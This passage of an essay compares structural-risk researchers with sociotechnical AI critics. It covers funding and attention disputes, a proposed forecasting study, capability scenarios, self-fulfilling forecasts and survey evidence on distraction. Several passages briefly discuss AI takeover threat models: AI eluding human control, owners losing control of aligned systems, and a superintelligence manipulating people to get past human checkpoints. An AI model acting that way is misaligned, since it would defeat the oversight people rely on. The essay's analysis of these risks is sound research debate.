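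These categories are hard to apply. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh graded a sample themselves, their initial agreement with the language model's scores was only moderate, at 0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own grades, so the later figures partly reflect the model's influence on their grading.

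Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data show that a few people connect the two fields. Only 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between them. Removing the 300 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations within a single field from 83.1% to 90.5%. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Many researchers apparently work on topics from both fields without collaborating with anyone in the other.

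Roytburg and Miller attribute the split to two complaints. Critics say that work on existential risk takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Engineers say that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. The first complaint is weaker if catastrophe is likely, so it depends partly on forecasts. The second is about what counts as a useful recommendation, which doesn't depend on forecasts.

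### A study of this dispute

None of this research directly measures the disagreement between structural-risk researchers and sociotechnical critics. The adversarial collaboration was between superforecasters and domain experts, and it defined catastrophe as extinction or near-extinction. That definition excludes a world in which people live comfortably but have no influence, as well as the spread of schemes like Robodebt.

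The podcast's guests are no better a sample, because nobody chose them to represent sociotechnical critics. The coding would also misplace some of those critics. In the debate on existential risk, the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence is an optimist's position. Bender would therefore probably be grouped with LeCun, although she is not at all optimistic about what the industry is doing. The studies of the literature include many critics, but they count citations and co-authors, which doesn't show what would change anyone's mind.

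A better study would recruit structural-risk researchers and several kinds of critic, including those who deny that AI is very capable and those, like Salvaggio, who accept that it works. Each camp would nominate its own members, and the money would come from funders both camps accept. The study would also need more than eleven people a side, because the critics differ so much among themselves.

The questions should be about influence. Participants might forecast how many governments in 2032 will let software cut off a benefit without an official who can overrule it, or whether firms that keep human approval will lose market share to firms that drop it. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried using structured interviews to find questions that matter to people. In them, 21 AI experts and three superforecasters came up with 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views.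 Interviewing critics in the same way would produce a different list, and comparing the two would be informative.

Some critics will refuse to give probabilities. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is that something will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Someone who finds both weak can then say so. A single percentage would hide the difference between ignorance and an even chance.

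Participants would then answer again under a randomly assigned assumption. Half would assume that AI stops improving tomorrow, and half that by 2035 it does most office work cheaply and reliably. Everyone would say what they expect to follow, which policies they favour, and whom they would hold responsible for harm. If the camps gave similar answers under the same assumption, their dispute would be mainly about forecasts. If they still predicted different consequences, it would be about causes. If they predicted the same consequences but favoured different policies or blamed different people, better evidence about AI would not resolve their disagreement.

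## What would remain if both sides accepted the same forecast

A thought experiment can partly substitute for the study that nobody has run. Suppose that structural-risk researchers and sociotechnical critics accept the same forecast of what AI will be able to do, what it will cost and who will formally be in charge of it. The forecast has to leave out what happens to wages, elections and courts, because including those outcomes would assume answers to the causal questions on which the two groups may still disagree.

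Three forecasts cover a wide range of possibilities. In the first, capability stalls near its level of late 2026. In the second, it keeps growing, but systems still make mistakes and people keep formal control. In the third, reliable systems, each aligned with its owner, do almost all cognitive work more cheaply than people. Few writers have addressed all three, so some of their views have to be inferred from arguments they made about other questions.

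### If capability stalls

If AI development stalled, the most demanding structural scenarios would lose their support because, as Jedlička observes, they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Structural-risk researchers would still have grounds for concern. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems can increase the danger from other sources, even without a misaligned AGI. For example, a government that had lost public trust through bad automated decisions might struggle to get people to follow its instructions in a pandemic.

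Among the critics, Vertesi and boyd, who also worked with Selbst on the framing trap paper, address this question with colleagues in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026). They describe a "Project of AI", the joint effort of companies, financiers and their political allies to build AI and, with it, a network of wealth and power. They say that "whether or not AGI appears or robots take our jobs", society will have to live with what this network leaves behind, such as data centres and a few firms' control over chips, models and cloud computing. If AI progress stalled, Bender would presumably add that this had proved her right about the technology, but Vertesi's argument doesn't depend on her being right.

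Both groups would therefore still worry about concentrated power, but could still disagree about its cause. Someone who thinks AI companies are powerful because customers find their products useful, or because investors expect the products to become much more useful, should expect a stall to weaken the companies. Vertesi and colleagues attribute the power mainly to deals among investors, chipmakers, cloud providers and governments, so they would presumably expect much of it to last. They note that the people now building AI were already rising in Silicon Valley after the dot-com crash, and gained more from the 2008 recession and the pandemic. That is decent evidence that such networks can survive a disappointment, although many dot-com firms did not.

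### If AI improves but errors persist

In a hypothetical benefits office, software recommends a decision on each claim, and an officer must approve or reject each recommendation. She handles 200 claims in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than two and a half minutes for each, and she rejects about one recommendation in a hundred.

Neither group would accept her signature as proof that a person is in control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It counts such a loss as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, so a researcher who took this view would ask whether the department still employs anyone who could decide a claim unaided, and what would happen if a minister tried to cancel the contract.

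Salvaggio asks which decisions institutions have "quietly removed from public deliberation", and who gains and who loses. He objects when a government saves time by shifting work onto a retiree it has wrongly denied benefits. He also fears that, because code is cheap to produce, officials will focus on problems that machines can represent and come to see awkward cases as a technical nuisance, when working through them is part of democracy. So he would presumably still object if the officer had twenty minutes for each claim but claimants had no say in the rules.

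The two groups disagree, though neither has said so directly, about whether institutions serve people because they need their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this is part of the reason. If so, persistent errors offer some protection, since somebody has to catch them. But Vertesi and colleagues describe offshore data workers who have hardly any power over the industry, even though all of it depends on them, because a company can move the work to another country. When an institution needs workers but no particular worker, they have little leverage unless they organise. Officers who correct software all day might end up in the same position.

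Kulveit and colleagues also argue that firms might prefer software that is no better than their staff, because employers must obey minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social contributions, while an AI system brings few equivalent costs. Suppose a clerk costs a firm $50,000 a year, of which $10,000 is payroll tax, and software that does the same work costs $45,000. The firm saves $5,000 by replacing her, but the government loses $10,000. A critic could accept this causal argument and still object to framing labour protections as a handicap, since workers fought for them.

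### If reliable AI does almost all cognitive work

In the future that Kulveit and colleagues have described in most detail, AI does the work and workers no longer earn the money that consumers spend. Their argument starts from two figures for the United States, where consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century. In the milder case of relative disempowerment, income from shares, redistribution or a basic income would keep people prosperous, and the usual statistics would look excellent, which could hide people's loss of power. At the extreme, almost all economic activity might go into computing for purposes that mean nothing to people.

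Few critics have said what would follow in this future, because many of them reject the forecast. The remark about AGI and robots is the clearest sign that Vertesi and colleagues would keep their argument and ask who owns the systems. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) raise a second objection that would still apply. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and they argue that putting economic value first is contentious. A machine that met the definition would show that the goal was reachable, but not that it was worth choosing or that OpenAI had any right to choose it for everyone else.

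The main causal question is whether the owners of such systems would keep control of them. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt it, Davidson expects they would, and many critics would probably agree with Davidson but consider that the worse outcome. Jedlička's objection that people might revolt would also still apply, because it is about what people do and takes the machines' abilities as given.

Another disagreement is about whose loss to count. To illustrate how well the economy serves people, Kulveit and colleagues describe a customer in a rich area who can reliably buy a cup of coffee because countless farmers, drivers and baristas have done their jobs. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is the consumer's perspective and that the coffee trade has its problems. A sociotechnical critic would be more likely to begin with the person who picked the beans. Someone who never had much influence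 over the economy may see "humanity" losing its influence as their own situation spreading to more people. The two sides could therefore agree about every event between now and 2050 and still interpret those events differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent requires a value judgement.

### Predictions that help themselves come true

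Some critics would reject this thought experiment. Bareis and colleagues repeat the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint about "if and then" reasoning. A writer begins with "if machines could do all cognitive work", works out what would follow, and soon discusses the consequences as if the machines were on their way. They think probabilities make this worse, because a claim that some measure would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a given percentage sounds precise and implies that somebody should act, however weak its premises are.

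Vertesi and colleagues go further and call much of the debate about AI a set of decoys. They describe five decoys, which draw attention away from the people who are accumulating power and help them accumulate it, whether or not anyone intended that.

- Arguments about what AI really is keep the label vague, which suits anyone raising money under it. In 2023 entrepreneurs, academics and charities suddenly had to present their work as a contribution to AI, or a critique of it, to get funds.
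- Talk of inevitability makes investment look necessary and refusal look pointless.
- Arguments about how many jobs AI will disrupt distract from firms that use it as an excuse for ordinary restructuring or for moving work abroad.
- Warnings about existential risk present the AI companies as the people best placed to prevent it.
- Calls for regulation can benefit the firms that make them. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI developers, and Vertesi and colleagues compare this to the railway owners who helped to write laws that kept out newcomers.

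Inevitability is the decoy most directly related to forecasts. A company predicts a transformation, and investors and governments pay for the chips and data centres it would require. Any setback becomes a reason to spend more. The predicted date can move without weakening belief much, as in religious movements that await a second coming. Eventually so much depends on the industry that nobody dares to let it fail.

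Belief in a forecast could well help make it come true, but only in part. If a department buys software to judge claims because it believes the forecast, the software has been adopted even if it can't judge them. The money that such belief attracts may bring the ability sooner, but belief alone doesn't produce it. The argument that forecasts fulfil themselves is therefore strong against forecasts of adoption but much weaker against forecasts of capability.

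Structural-risk researchers have a self-fulfilling forecast of their own, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect machines to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, and the lack of trained people then makes the machines necessary. For example, a country might have 1,000 translators, with 5% retiring each year and 50 new ones replacing them. If gloomy forecasts cut the intake to 20 a year, only about 760 translators would be left after ten years, even if translation software had not improved. Clients who could no longer find a translator would turn to the software, and the forecast would seem to have been right. So both groups have reason to be careful about how they publish forecasts.

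Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are concerned with goals more than with predictions. They list six traps, a term they take from Selbst's paper, which they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- assuming that everyone means the same thing by a term;
- doing bad science with vague concepts;
- presenting political choices as technical ones;
- letting luck or incentives pick the goal;
- using a tool's supposed generality to put off hard decisions;
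- leaving out affected communities and other disciplines.

A shared goal directs money and computing power, so it influences which future we get. The critics cite an argument that the neural-network methods behind today's AI revived in the 2010s largely because suitable chips were available. But they don't claim that forecasting AGI brings it about, and they admit they can't rule out a better definition of AGI that avoids the traps. They would rather have many specific goals, with computing power spread more evenly among them.

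Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that predictions of catastrophe increase investment. Funding for generative AI had risen almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. This is plausible, though the warnings could still have made a smaller contribution, and the argument about inevitability applies to promises as well as warnings.

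It is harder to say what evidence would count against Vertesi and colleagues' argument. If safety research, regulation, consultation with affected communities and even criticism of biased algorithms can all strengthen the industry, almost any event is consistent with it. But one of their comparisons could be tested. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI as a technology, while its Digital Markets Act regulates the conduct of companies that control access to markets, which they consider closer to the real problem. If the AI Act turned out to restrain large companies more than the Digital Markets Act did, their argument would look weaker.

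### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

The older and simpler complaint is that warnings about the future draw attention away from present harm. In the BBC article that Tech Policy Lab reproduces in part, Bender describes companies that say "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. *Big bang, low bar* quotes *Nature*'s editors, who asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

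Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individual readers. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 British and the rest American. One group saw five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

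The table shows how the existential headlines affected those ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
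| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, and there is no consistent sign that they became less worried about present harm. In every group in Study 3, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Worry about present harm did fall by 0.42 points in Study 2, as the distraction claim predicts, and the result only just missed significance after the correction. The fall did not recur in Study 3, whose published figures imply a margin of error of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. That makes a fall as large as Study 2's unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. The two studies also asked the question differently, since participants in Study 2 rated only one statement about each kind of outcome and those in Study 3 rated all of them.

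"Do not distract" is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence supports, and it applies to only one kind of distraction. Reading five headlines in a survey is not much like following years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while a legislature has limited time and has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction of individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

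Whether alarm about extinction draws institutions away from AI's present harms depends largely on whether their total attention to AI is fixed. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends ten days a year on present harms, and alarm about extinction leads it to spend three days on that subject. If its total stays at ten days, present harms get seven, but if the alarm persuades party leaders to give AI fifteen days, present harms get twelve. Bareis and colleagues assume something like the first case, because politicians and the public have limited attention. Swoboda and colleagues argue for the second, and point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) A few bills from one state don't settle this causal question, but records of hearings,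 grants and regulators' staffing over several years would be much better evidence and could answer it.

Those records would not resolve the objection from Vertesi and colleagues. They say that even attention to biased algorithms and to suicides in which chatbots played a part, which they call reprehensible harms, can serve the industry if it is limited to the product. By that argument, the experiments' headlines about immediate harms would also be decoys, because Vertesi and colleagues think the public is being distracted from the network of power, rather than from present harm as Bender thinks. The experiments also reveal little about how readers would respond to a structural-risk argument, because the headlines about AI eluding human control did not mention people losing influence in a prosperous economy.

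### What AI will do, and who decides

The third reason for avoiding forecasts seems at first to be about grammar, like Bender and Inie's objection to sentences that present the system as the one acting. For example, "AI will replace a fifth of our claims staff by 2030" leaves out the managers who would make that decision. Nearly all the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed likewise present AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow.

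One reply to the objection that a forecast leaves out the people making the decisions is to add them to it. "Most large insurers will choose to dismiss a fifth of their claims staff by 2030 if regulators let software settle claims" is still a forecast, and a better one, because it includes who decides and on what condition. This resolves the objection when the people were missing only from the wording.

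Structural-risk theories sometimes leave people with nothing to decide. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". If competition really is that strong, the wording is accurate, but if it isn't, the forecast excuses choices that managers could have made differently. Rewording the sentence can't settle how strong competition is.

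Critics have the same difficulty saying who decides. Vertesi and colleagues doubt that chief executives are the right people to hold to account, because boards, investors and financiers limit what they can do, and removing one participant doesn't stop power from flowing through the rest. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a very similar point when they argue that a replacement would have faced the same pressures. Here the critics' explanation is also structural, and it makes blame just as hard to assign.

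### What a refusal to forecast leaves undecided

A government that declines to forecast must still spend its budget, and its spending will suit some futures better than others. Suppose a ten-year retraining programme for office workers would bring a net gain of $10 billion if people still do most office work, and a net loss of $5 billion if machines do nearly all of it. The programme is worth funding if the chance of that loss is below two thirds. A minister who funds it without naming a probability acts as if she had put the chance below two thirds.

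This reply works when the best policy differs from one future to another and there isn't enough money for both policies. It fails when one policy does well in every future, as some of the critics' proposals may. Vertesi and colleagues suggest higher taxes on capital gains, stronger antitrust enforcement and fewer loopholes. As a rough illustration, suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, and workers receive 60% of national income, with the rest going to capital. Its revenue is 24% of national income, and would drop to 16.5% if the workers' share fell to 10%. With a 25% tax on capital income, revenue would start at 28% and drop only to 25.5%, ignoring any effect of the tax on investment. A critic could support such a tax because of today's inequality, without forecasting anything, and it would also prepare the state for a future she considers fantasy.

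The other reply is that some safeguards take longer to build than the warning would allow. Say a department needs eight years to train and promote appeal officers who can decide a hard claim without software, but would close its last manual office within three years of finding the software reliable. If it waits for that finding before it starts training, claimants will have no competent human appeal for at least five years.

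Swoboda and colleagues make a related case against what they call the checkpoints argument, which holds that humanity will have many chances to intervene before AI becomes dangerous. Steven Pinker's version is that anyone afraid of a malevolent, tamper-proof computer should not build one. Others say that people could refuse to automate the whole economy, keep AI away from weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unpromising, because a superintelligence could raise money and manipulate people to get past them. A critic who doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to accept that, but can still accept the example of the appeal officers because it assumes only reliable software and a department that wants to work quickly.

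She might answer that society should reduce recklessness, greed and poor oversight anyway, and that doing so would also deal with the distant dangers. Swoboda and colleagues examine this as the argument from human frailty and find it partly right. They object that working out which weaknesses matter most for a given danger requires studying that danger. Training appeal officers is a good idea in any case, but nobody would know to start eight years early without considering when the manual office might close.

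The reply about time holds when the harm would be hard to reverse, the safeguard is slow to build, and building it does little damage if the forecast proves wrong. The last condition fails more often than safety advocates tend to admit. If the danger never came, a licensing agency like the one Altman proposed would have protected a few large firms from competition with no safety benefit, a harm critics already expect from AI. Appeal officers, by contrast, would still have corrected some errors, at the cost of their salaries.

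### Which disagreements are causal and which are about framing

The causal disagreements that survive a shared forecast are ones that evidence could narrow, at least in principle.

| Causal question | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- |
| Does the industry's power depend on how useful AI is? | Whether its influence lasts after investors lose faith |
| Does being needed give workers influence? | Pay and bargaining power of people who check or train AI |
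| Would owners keep control of reliable, aligned systems? | Very little before such systems exist |
| How far do forecasts produce what they predict? | Investment, and applications for training, after prominent forecasts |
| Does talk of catastrophe displace work on present harm? | Hearings, grants and regulators' staffing over several years |

The two sides would still disagree about framing even if all five questions were answered. A structural-risk researcher may count the influence that humanity as a whole loses, while a critic counts the influence that particular groups never had. The researcher uses the most serious terms only for losses that nobody can reverse, and the critic objects that a wrongful denial of benefits is already final for a claimant who dies before the appeal. They may also disagree about whether an unproven danger deserves public money, which is partly about how bad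 it would be to be wrong and partly about who should have to prove what.

The question of who decides belongs on both lists. Whether a different chief executive would have dismissed the same staff is a causal question, and comparing similar firms could help answer it. But suppose almost anyone in her position would have done the same. One person will conclude that the incentives need changing and that blaming her is beside the point. Another will say that she signed the order and was well paid to do so, and that the law can hold her responsible whatever her rivals would have done.
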